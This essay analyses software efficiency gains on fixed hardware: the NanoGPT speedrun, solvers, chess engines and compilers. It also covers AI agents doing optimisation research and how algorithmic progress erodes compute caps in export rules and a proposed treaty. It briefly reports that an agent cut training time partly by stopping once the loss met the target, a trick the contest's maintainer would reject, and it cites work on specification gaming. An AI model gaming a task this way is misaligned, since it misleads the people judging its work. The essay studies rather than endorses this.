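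If the gaming card were the largest machine that existed, very little of this gain in capability would remain. Even at a generous 100 trillion FLOP a second, the card would need about 230 years to train the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. If training methods improved by a factor of 1.6 per year, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the training time would fall to one year after nearly 12 years of progress. The card would also run short of memory, because training has to store several numbers for every weight.

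## How fast do the gains arrive, and do they run out?

By one estimate, a gaming card could train Llama 3 in a year after nearly 12 years of progress in training methods. This assumes that the methods keep improving by a factor of 1.6 per year. Few records of software progress on fixed hardware cover such a long period, so most ten-year figures are extrapolations.

### The records on one scale

If a speedup *S* over *t* years continues at the same pace, then

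decade factor = *S*^(10/*t*)

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, for example, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match a version released eight years later. The annual factor is 32^(1/8), or 1.54, and the decade factor is 32^(10/8), or 76. The other records compare as follows:

| Record | Period | Speedup | Annual factor | Decade factor | Basis of the decade factor |
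|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled code | 2010–2020 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.01–1.02 | 1.1–1.2 | Measured |
| Console games | A console's lifetime | 1.5–7 | 1.04–1.21 | 1.5–7 | Pieced together from several machines |
| Voyager's on-board data handling | 1977–1986 | 2–4.2 | 1.08–1.17 | 2.2–4.9 | Extrapolated from 9 years |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 9 | 1.12 | 3 | Measured over 20 years |
| Mixed-integer problems | 2001–2020 | 50 | 1.22 | 7 | Measured over 20 years |
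| Linear programming, earlier | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.66 | 158 | Measured over 16 years |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | 32 | 1.54 | 76 | Extrapolated from 8 years |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 17 | 2013–2024 | 190 | 1.61 | 118 | Two tests multiplied, 11 years |
| Language model training | 2019–2026 | about 30 | 1.6 | 110 | Extrapolated from 7 years |
| The same, with better data | 2019–2026 | about 300 | 2.2 | 2,700 | Extrapolated from 7 years |

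The training figures are savings in FLOP rather than in running time.

Small differences grow quickly when extrapolated to a decade. The uncertainty range for the 32-fold chess result, 30 to 35, becomes 70 to 85. A 300-fold gain in seven years is about 2.26-fold per year, and using that rate instead of the rounded 2.2 would raise the last decade factor in the table from 2,700 to about 3,500. The NanoGPT speedrun isn't in the table because its 31-fold speedup in the first 22 months would imply a decade factor of about 150 million.

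Software gains in linear programming amount to a factor of 158 per decade in one period and 3 per decade in another that overlaps it. A rate measured over one period can be a poor guide to the rate in another, even for the same kind of problem.

### A plateau that ended

Almost nobody expected the earlier gain, according to Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). The standard method, the simplex algorithm, moves from corner to corner along the edges of the set of allowed answers until no neighbouring corner is better. By the mid-1980s it had been developed for nearly 40 years, its basic form had hardly changed for over a decade, and programmers had tuned it closely to their machines. Most people therefore expected further gains to come only from faster computers.

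In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a practical method that cuts through the interior of the set instead. Other researchers saw its connection with older work on nonlinear problems and developed the barrier algorithms that solvers still use. Karmarkar's method also revived work on the simplex algorithm. Between 1988 and 2004, CPLEX's linear programming code became about 3,300 times faster, counting the fastest of its three methods on each problem, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. Progress slowed again after 2004.

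Mixed-integer solvers also had a plateau, with their basic form changing little from the early 1970s until the late 1990s. In 1998 CPLEX's developers used the backlog of old theorems, and Gurobi estimates that this release alone brought a more than tenfold speedup. In the comparison of CPLEX versions from 1997 and 2002, the total speedup was 12-fold, so one release may have produced over nine tenths of the five-year gain on a logarithmic scale. The annual factor of 1.64 is an average that probably doesn't match the speedup in any single year.

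### The speedrun after its fast start

The NanoGPT speedrun has also sped up and slowed down:

| Period | Training time | Speedup | Equivalent annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.99 minutes | 15 | 70 |
| January to July 2025 | 2.99 to 2.86 minutes | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 2.86 to 1.43 minutes | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| March to October 2026 | 1.43 minutes to 39.9 seconds | 2.2 | 3.7 |
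| 28 October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 6.0 | one record |

In March 2026, 22 months into the contest, the gains appeared to be levelling off. The total speedup was 31-fold, and the first eight months had produced a 15-fold speedup, or 79% of the gain on a logarithmic scale (ln(15) / ln(31)). By October the total had reached 68-fold, and the share from those eight months had fallen to 64%. Brunborg's lookup table then reduced that share to 45%.

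Progress in the flat half-year of 2025 was slightly faster than it appears. Jordan changed the timing rules in February, and that change and a later software update together added about five seconds to the standing record. With consistent timing, the speedup was about 1.07x. Jordan also accepted at least two records from those months that narrowly missed the target, with a loss of 3.281 instead of 3.28.

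The NanoGPT speedrun picked up again after its 15-fold speedup mainly because of one newcomer, who had been studying language models for six months in spare time. The newcomer came up with most of the changes behind the 20% drop described in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, where one commenter had believed the contest was saturated. The gains of 2026 were uneven too. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported a time of 77.5 seconds in June, so most of the improvement between March and October came in the last four months.

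### Three ways to extend a curve

Suppose a program has become 10 times faster in five years. If it keeps speeding up by the same factor each year, it will become another 10 times faster in the next five.

If the gains saturate, the forecast depends on the maximum possible speedup. This estimate assumes that programmers achieve the same fraction of the remaining gain, on a logarithmic scale, in each five-year period. If the maximum is 1,000-fold, the tenfold speedup of the first five years was one third of the possible gain, because ln(10) / ln(1,000) = 1/3. The next five years add a third of what remains, which brings the total to 5/9 of the possible gain, or a speedup of 1,000^(5/9), about 46-fold.

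If progress comes in jumps, the next five years may bring nothing or a great deal. The last row below assumes tenfold jumps that arrive at random, one every five years on average:

| Pattern | Speedup in years 5–10 | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant annual factor | 10 | 100 |
| Saturation, ceiling of 1,000 | 4.6 | 46 |
| Saturation, ceiling of 20 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Random tenfold jumps | 1 (37% chance), 10 (37%), 100 or more (26%) | 10, 100, 1,000 or more |

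All four rows are compatible with the same first five years, so a good fit to those years does little to tell them apart.

The longer records look most like jumps with small, steady gains in between. SAT solvers' performance jumped every few years, and Stockfish's jumped when it adopted a neural network. Averaging over hundreds of problems and 20 years hides most of these jumps, which is one reason the solver figures look like smooth exponential growth.

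Because gains come in jumps, a flat stretch is also weak evidence of a ceiling. A saturating curve fitted to the speedrun in July 2025 would have implied a maximum speedup of about 16, and entrants have since reached 403. But assuming a constant annual factor of improvement is usually too optimistic when the first years include a lot of catching up. A sensible forecast for years five to ten would therefore centre on a smaller gain than in the first five, while allowing a real chance of either no gain or a larger one.

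### What sets the pace

The fastest gains come on tasks that nobody has worked on yet. vineeth98 set up a contest to find the fastest way to train an existing small language model further until it solves 57% of a set of school mathematics problems. The starting program took 11 minutes 57 seconds. Three days later somebody had cut this to 1 minute 44 seconds, 6.9 times as fast, partly by discarding training examples and calculating the loss in pieces to save memory. The best time on a second task in the same contest was still that of its starting program.

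Neglected problems also tend to gain more within one company's software. Gurobi made version 14.0 of its solver 26% faster on ordinary mixed-integer problems, which it has worked on since 2009, but more than twice as fast on problems that also contain nonlinear formulas. In an earlier Gurobi comparison on a difficult class of problems whose formulas multiply variables together, version 13.0 was 126 times faster than version 9.0, released about six years before. A 92-fold speedup on ordinary mixed-integer problems took about 16 years. Both figures probably overstate the gains, but in the same way.

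The number of contributors affects progress most when a project has few of them. HiGHS's mixed-integer solver stopped getting faster when its author left, and progress on the speedrun picked up again when one newcomer arrived. In projects this small, a slowdown may reflect who is available to work on them more than how much improvement is still possible.

Progress lasts longer when the goal is open-ended. Koch and colleagues point out that people formulate problems with current solvers in mind, so they attempt harder problems as solvers improve. Developers therefore never run out of difficult problems, although each new idea helps a smaller subset of them. Some methods also reach their limit on individual problems. Of 339 mixed-integer problems, solvers from 2001 could solve two without branching, and solvers from 2020 could solve 25, so branching can't be reduced any further on those 25.

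The time needed to reach a fixed target can stop falling for reasons that have little to do with the task. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a contest to train a model that makes predictions from databases of linked tables. The time fell from 41 minutes 20 seconds to 305.6 seconds, a speedup of 8.1. But checking the model's accuracy takes 183 of those seconds, and training takes only 123. Even if training took no time, the total would fall by only another factor of 1.7. The model scored 0.871 at the first scheduled check, against a target of 0.816, so it had probably reached the target earlier. Entrants may now save more time by changing the checks than by improving the training.

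Ideas from outside a field can restart its progress, as Karmarkar's did. Stockfish's neural network came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Two NanoGPT records came only from upgrading PyTorch, the software library the training program runs on. One of these upgrades cut the training time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0.

### Compilers, a slow case

Programmers have worked on compilers since the 1950s, so the easy gains are gone. In 1998 Todd Proebsting suggested, partly as a joke, that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. Switching on a compiler's optimisations makes a program roughly four times faster, which amounts to two doublings over the roughly 36 years researchers had been developing them. Proebsting chose the numbers to echo Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months.

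Scott (2001) tested the claim in *On Proebsting's Law*, using two standard sets of programs on one type of workstation. On average, optimisation sped up programs that work mainly with whole numbers by a factor of 3.3 and scientific programs by a factor of 8.1. Spread over the 45 years since 1955, these gains come to about 3% and 5% a year.

Even with optimisation switched off, the whole-number programs benefited from some techniques that early compilers lacked, so 3.3 may be too low. The factor of 8.1 may be too high, because it compares results from the manufacturer's own tuned compiler with those from a different, free compiler, and some of the gap may come from the change of compiler.

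Comparing an old compiler with a new one is more direct. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post that shares Scott's title, compares the 2010 and 2020 versions of the LLVM compiler on a library that processes 3D shapes. Proebsting's law predicts that code would run 1.5 times as fast after those ten years. Most of the code ran only 10–20% faster, a rate at which speed would double about every 50 years. Some of it ran up to 5% slower, and compiling with optimisation took about twice as long. The test was done in one evening. The library's programmer had already tuned its code carefully, so ordinary code might have gained more.

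Compilers improve slowly partly because they must preserve what a program does. A compiler can speed up a search through an unsorted table, but it will hardly ever add an index, because that would require reorganising the data. Most of its gains therefore come from using the hardware more fully, which has a limit. Solver developers, by contrast, can change the method.

### How much of the headroom is gone?

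For a single routine on a known chip, engineers can estimate from the hardware the greatest possible speedup, and therefore how much of it has been achieved. Recursive used a test that scores 235 such routines, with 1 as the estimated optimum. Its system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, closing 18% of the gap to the optimum.

Language model training has no known ceiling of this kind, but trying several guesses shows how much the realised share depends on them. For the NanoGPT speedrun, the results are:

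| Assumed greatest speedup | Share in March 2026 (31-fold) | Share before the lookup table (68-fold) | Share with the lookup table (403-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | ceiling passed | ceiling passed |
| 100 | 75% | 92% | ceiling passed |
| 1,000 | 50% | 61% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 37% | 52% |

After the 68-fold speedup, a ceiling of 100 would leave room for a further factor of only 1.5, while a ceiling of 100,000 would leave room for almost 1,500. Both ceilings were defensible guesses early in 2026. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach expects the contest to reach a limit eventually but thinks training efficiency could first improve by several more orders of magnitude, especially if entrants can make larger changes to the network's design. Three more orders of magnitude would put the ceiling at 68,000 and the realised share at 38%.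 That ceiling is an informed guess, and no measurement yet supports it over one ten times lower.

The lookup table also shows that a ceiling depends on what the rules allow. A limit of 100 might have been right for programs that learn everything during the timed run on the graphics chips, but it could not apply to a program that also looks up continuations in a table. Gundlach warns that start-up work and data loading will take up a growing share of such short runs, so run times may stop improving while training methods still improve.

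### Years and effort

All these rates use calendar years, which are a poor measure of how much work people did. Nobody set a NanoGPT record between 6 June and 4 October 2024. The record time then fell from 31.4 minutes to 2.99 within 15 weeks, so most of the "eight-month" gain arrived in less than half that period.

The contest's larger version, for a model with 350 million weights, shows an even sharper break. For almost eight months, Jordan lists no improvement on the starting time of 5.8 hours. In January 2025 Jordan enlarged the program from the small contest and cut the time to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup in one record. The next three months brought only a further 1.2-fold speedup. The 12-fold speedup came from months of work on the smaller contest, though a graph by date would show nearly all of the larger contest's progress on a single day.

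Equal periods can also contain very different amounts of work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Over two weeks, AI agents made about 10,000 training runs and cut the number of steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. The runs used about 14,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 42 chips running nonstop. The first three days of vineeth98's contest brought a 6.9-fold speedup, which would compound to a factor of about 10¹⁰² if repeated every three days for a year.

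Gains would be better measured per experiment, chip-hour or working hour than per year, but most records leave out failed attempts, and companies rarely publish how many people worked on a release. An annual factor therefore combines how much work people did with how much that work achieved. The decade factor of 7 for mixed-integer solvers assumes companies will keep paying developers to improve them.

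## Can AI agents compress a decade of optimisation?

Solvers and chess engines have improved only as fast as a fairly small number of skilled people could work on them. AI agents might remove that limit. An agent is a language model that writes code, runs it and uses the results to choose what to try next. If thousands of agents can work cheaply and continuously, gains that would have taken ten years might arrive in one. The NanoGPT speedrun is a good test of this, because agents can start from a known record and people have already shown how much faster the program can become.

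### Agents in the speedrun

In 2025, agents could hardly reproduce improvements that people had already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 19 records, each time giving them the program behind the previous record and asking them to produce the next. Without hints, the agents recovered no more than a fifth of the human speedup. They struggled even when the hints described the improvement in detail.

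By April 2026, the official list credited four records to agents, each jointly with a person. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate. One agent did notice that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have weaker ideas than people, and many recent human records were no deeper. The list leaves out failed attempts and doesn't show how much the people guided the agents.

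METR then tested six models on the record program of March 2026. Each agent had up to five days, 32 H100 chips and $10,000 to spend. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1%. Two older models found no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1%. By that estimate, Opus 4.8 kept up with a person until it had spent about $3,300 and then fell behind. Some of its gain came from stopping the training as soon as the loss reached the target, a trick that the contest's maintainer would have rejected.

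In the trial that cut the optimiser track's record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, the agents also had a lot of help. Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to restart one or steer it away from a method it kept using. The agents relied heavily on ideas that human entrants were publishing at the time. In one phase, when they had to use only original ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline.

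A larger experiment in August removed most of this help. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 runs without internet access, each on eight H200 chips. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry claimed 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best result for each model, including these:

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human entry closed | Days |
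|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 made about half of its progress on the first day. But the whole gap, from 3,290 steps to 2,600, is a speedup of only 1.27 times. The speedup is smaller if the better methods make each step slower, because this track ignores the time per step. The results are also noisy. Two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs.

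None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's entries, but only to 3,234 in August, when it couldn't. It also had much less time in August, so access to human ideas explains only part of the difference.

Agents did much worse in another test. According to Prime Intellect, the company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s, again without internet access, and the agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The two tests used different tasks and time limits. Together they show that the best agents can rediscover many known improvements to a small program within days, at least when they can quickly check whether each change worked. They give little reason to expect agents to go far beyond what people have published.

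Newer models are improving quickly at such tasks. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 saved time mostly by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable improved a stronger starting program that neither of the others could improve. In a later evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

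Most of the agents' gains came from adjusting settings or combining known methods. The largest gain on the main track in 2026 came from a different kind of idea, Brunborg's use of the server's idle CPUs. An agent might have thought of it too, but the optimiser track's rules would have prohibited it.

### Faster code in working systems

Agents have also sped up software that companies use every day. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The method therefore works only where a computer can judge the result.

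AlphaEvolve made one routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The routine must have taken up only about 5% of that time, so speeding it up further could never have saved more than 5%. AlphaEvolve also wrote a program for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they are small compared with the factors of 7 or 100 that solvers and chess engines have gained in a decade.

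AlphaEvolve also improved on Strassen's method of matrix multiplication for one case. Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 49 multiplications to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 if the entries are complex numbers. For matrices of size 4,096, using the new method at every level reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of (49/48)⁶, or about 1.13, while Strassen's own discovery reduced it by a factor of about five. The new method is an algorithmic gain on a problem people had studied for over fifty years, though it would not necessarily run faster on a chip.

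People working with agents may achieve more than agents alone. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an existing model further. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The study did not compare either model with working without AI.

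Results from inside OpenAI are just as uneven. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Better code of this kind lets the same chip serve a model faster. OpenAI had warned in September that the overall pace of AI research probably won't rise as fast as such measures, because the research has many potential bottlenecks.

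### What a doubling of effort buys

At METR's price of $2,500 per 1%, it would cost only about $1.2 million in labour to make training 110 times more efficient, which is the decade factor for language models. AI companies spend far more than that on research each year and get much less, so the price must rise as the easier improvements run out. A common model describes how quickly:

*A* = *k* × *E*^*r*

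Here *A* is the software's speed, *E* is the total research effort so far and *k* is a constant. The returns parameter *r* is the number of times *A* doubles when *E* doubles once. The formula follows from assuming that the growth rate of *A* equals current effort times *A*^(−*β*), so progress becomes harder as the software improves. Adding up the effort over time gives *r* = 1/*β*.

Suppose a team of constant size has worked on a program for ten years. Another ten years of work would double *E*, and agents that work ten times as fast as the team could do it in one year. This would make the program 2^*r* times faster, which is 1.4 times for *r* = 0.5, 2 times for *r* = 1 and 4 times for *r* = 2. If the team had instead been growing by 25% a year for a long time, its next decade of work would multiply *E* by 9.3, so agents would have to do more than eight times all the work done so far to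 match that decade.

The outcome changes if the agents are improving the software that they themselves run on. If their program becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents, and research effort doubles too. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the times are:

| *r* | Second doubling (years) | Ten doublings, a speedup of 1,024 (years) |
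|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1,023 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 |

Without new chips, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The formula puts no limit on software gains, but a real machine does, so the lower rows of the table can hold only while software is still far from that limit. The formula also assumes that every gain allows more agents to run. A better training method might not, because it can reduce the compute needed to train a model without reducing the compute needed to run it.

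*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates *r* for several kinds of software. Its central estimates are about 0.8 for Stockfish, slightly above 1 for linear programming, and higher for computer vision and SAT solvers. The uncertainty is large, partly because few projects record how many hours people worked, so researchers have to use substitutes such as the number of contributors or published papers.

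The speedrun shows how much the estimate of *r* depends on what counts as effort. METR estimates that entrants had put in about $50,000 worth of labour by January 2025 and $250,000 by April 2026. Effort grew fivefold over that period while the program became about 2.3 times faster, so *r* is ln(2.3) / ln(5), or 0.5. But early entrants copied many ideas from published research, which those figures leave out. If that research had cost even $150,000, total effort would only have doubled, from $200,000 to $400,000, and *r* would be 1.2, which is above the threshold instead of well below it.

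### Would agents run out of experiments?

Research effort includes computing as well as labour. Someone has to test each idea, and if the number of chips is fixed, a million agents may spend most of their time waiting for a turn. Economists describe such cases with a formula that combines two inputs:

pace of research = (½ × *C*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*C* is the computing available for experiments and *L* is the labour, both relative to today. The number *ρ* determines how well one can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). Below 1, a shortage of computing limits the pace however much labour there is. With computing held at today's level, the results are:

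| *σ* | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Compressing ten years into one requires ten times the usual pace. A thousandfold increase in labour would be enough if *σ* is 0.83, but no amount of labour would be if *σ* is 0.67.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated *σ* using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave a value of about 2.6, which would make labour a good substitute for computing. A second model accounted for the growing size of the best AI systems, because a realistic test on a model ten times larger needs at least ten times the computing. It gave a value near zero, which would mean that extra labour is almost useless without more chips. The data cover only four companies and can't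 show which model is right.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks computing would limit AI researchers less than the pessimistic estimates suggest. They could learn more from small experiments, choose their tests more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson also points out that algorithmic progress has not obviously slowed, even though companies' largest models have grown so fast that researchers can run fewer tests at full scale. Better software also reduces the computing each test needs. After the speedrun's 68-fold speedup, the same eight chips can train 68 times as many models of that size in a day.

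Agents already run many experiments. Karpathy's carried out 700 in two days (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). They may waste many of them, since experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of METR's speedrun trials. By contrast, two leading human entrants told METR that they had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records, 25 between them, and one said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

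The August trials support part of Davidson's argument. The same program's results vary by chance from run to run, so an agent can easily mistake luck for progress. In 42 of about 100 trials, agents discovered that this variation is much smaller if two programs start from the same random numbers, which let them detect smaller improvements with the same computing. Prime Intellect found that the models had similar ideas and that the better models differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one unlucky run or because of a bug in their own code, while stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas when the program had changed.

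Small experiments can also mislead. Kimi K3 used a quick simulation to improve the step in which Muon makes the strengths of different patterns nearly equal. In the simulation, the new version brought them all within 0.1% of the same value, while the usual version left them between 0.68 and 1.13. In real training, the new version's loss was slightly worse, at 3.289 instead of 3.287. The agent found this out with one short run, but a similar check on a frontier model could occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and an improvement that depends on scale may not show up in any smaller test.

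The speedrun is therefore a favourable case for agents, and evidence from the largest models is much harder to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This could be an early sign of agents speeding up research, but OpenAI did not hold its chips fixed, so the trend alone cannot separate the agents' contribution from the effect of more computing power.

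For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators saw internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The evaluators had seen all of that evidence and wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

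## Do limits on chips lose their force as software improves?

Software progress on fixed chips matters to governments because several laws and proposals restrict AI by limiting computing power. If training methods keep improving by a factor of 1.6 per year, a limit that prevents dangerous models today may fail to prevent them in ten years.

### Why governments count chips

Chips are easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, and skilled people can change employers, but chips are physical objects made in factories. The largest training runs need thousands of them, in buildings that use enough electricity to be hard to hide.

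The supply chain is also narrow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those processors. Inspectors could therefore watch a few factories instead of every programmer in the world, although China is building its own supply chain.

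Finding chips that companies have already bought is harder. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Suppose a dangerous project needs 10,000 chips today. If better software divides that number by 1.6 each year, the project will need only 100 in about ten years, and inspectors may miss it.

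### Legal thresholds and export controls

Existing laws mostly use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers may exceed these thresholds, but they must then do things like report serious safety incidents. As software improves, a developer can train an equally capable model with less compute, stay below the threshold and avoid these duties. The EU's law lets the European Commission change its threshold when algorithms improve.

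US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed in guidance that it also requires licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches. But Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and repeated this in 2014.

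A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

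TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it has 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s. That many chips could provide the 2.8 million chip-hours used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. After ten years of software progress at a factor of 1.6 per year, 758 H100s could train a model that would take about 83,000 of them today.

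Governments can relax limits on chips before better software weakens them. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended US controls to the weights of some advanced models and set allocations of processing performance for individual countries. Four months later, the next administration said it would not enforce the framework, and a rule in November 2026 formally removed most of it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China.

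### A treaty that caps training runs

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, with much stricter limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require on-site inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would not need approval. The treaty would also cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, because developers have published the weights of many powerful models and nobody can recall them.

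The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. A group of chips this size could therefore secretly exceed the lower threshold, but would take impractically long to reach the upper one.

DeepSeek-V3's training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would already have applied to a leading model of 2024. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

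### What a fixed cap allows after ten years

If training becomes more efficient by a factor of *a* per year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* FLOP allows a model that would need a larger run with today's methods:

equivalent run today = *C* × *a*^*t*

The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The factor of 1.6 is the rate for small language models. The factor of 2.8 is Ho and colleagues' central estimate from published models, in which the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Scher and colleagues base their factor of 3 on the same work. The 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier averages a factor of 2.5 per year. The last column uses the treaty's assumptions about the speed of an H100.

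| Years from now | Annual factor | Equivalent run today (FLOP) | H100s needed to do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10²⁴ | 32 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 340 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3,500 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5,500 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 × 10²⁸ | 950,000 |

After ten years, the gains from the two rates of software progress differ by a factor of about 270. The rate therefore matters more than whether negotiators set the first cap at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, which differ by a factor of 10.

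The limit on unmonitored chips also loosens. In a year, 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. After five years of software progress at a factor of 1.6 per year, the same computation would achieve as much as 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP does today, slightly more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. Such a run would be illegal without approval, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice it. Faster chips make it cheaper to reach this limit but don't loosen it, because the limit is on total performance rather than the number of chips.

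### Lowering the cap every year

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for instance, an international agency can lower its limit on computing to compensate for better algorithms. To keep the effect constant, the agency would have to divide the cap by *a* every year, a cut of 37.5% if *a* is 1.6 and 64% if it is 2.8. After ten years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 9 × 10²¹ at the lower factor and 3 × 10¹⁹ at the higher one.

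The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall just as fast, and it starts at only 16 chips:

| The limit falls to | At 1.6 per year | At 2.8 per year |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 5.9 years | 2.7 years |
| One gaming card | 10.8 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume a gaming card performs 100 trillion FLOP per second, about a tenth of what the treaty assumes for an H100. Beyond that point, inspectors would have to monitor home computers to keep the limit equally strict. Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion using their factor of 3. They doubt anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

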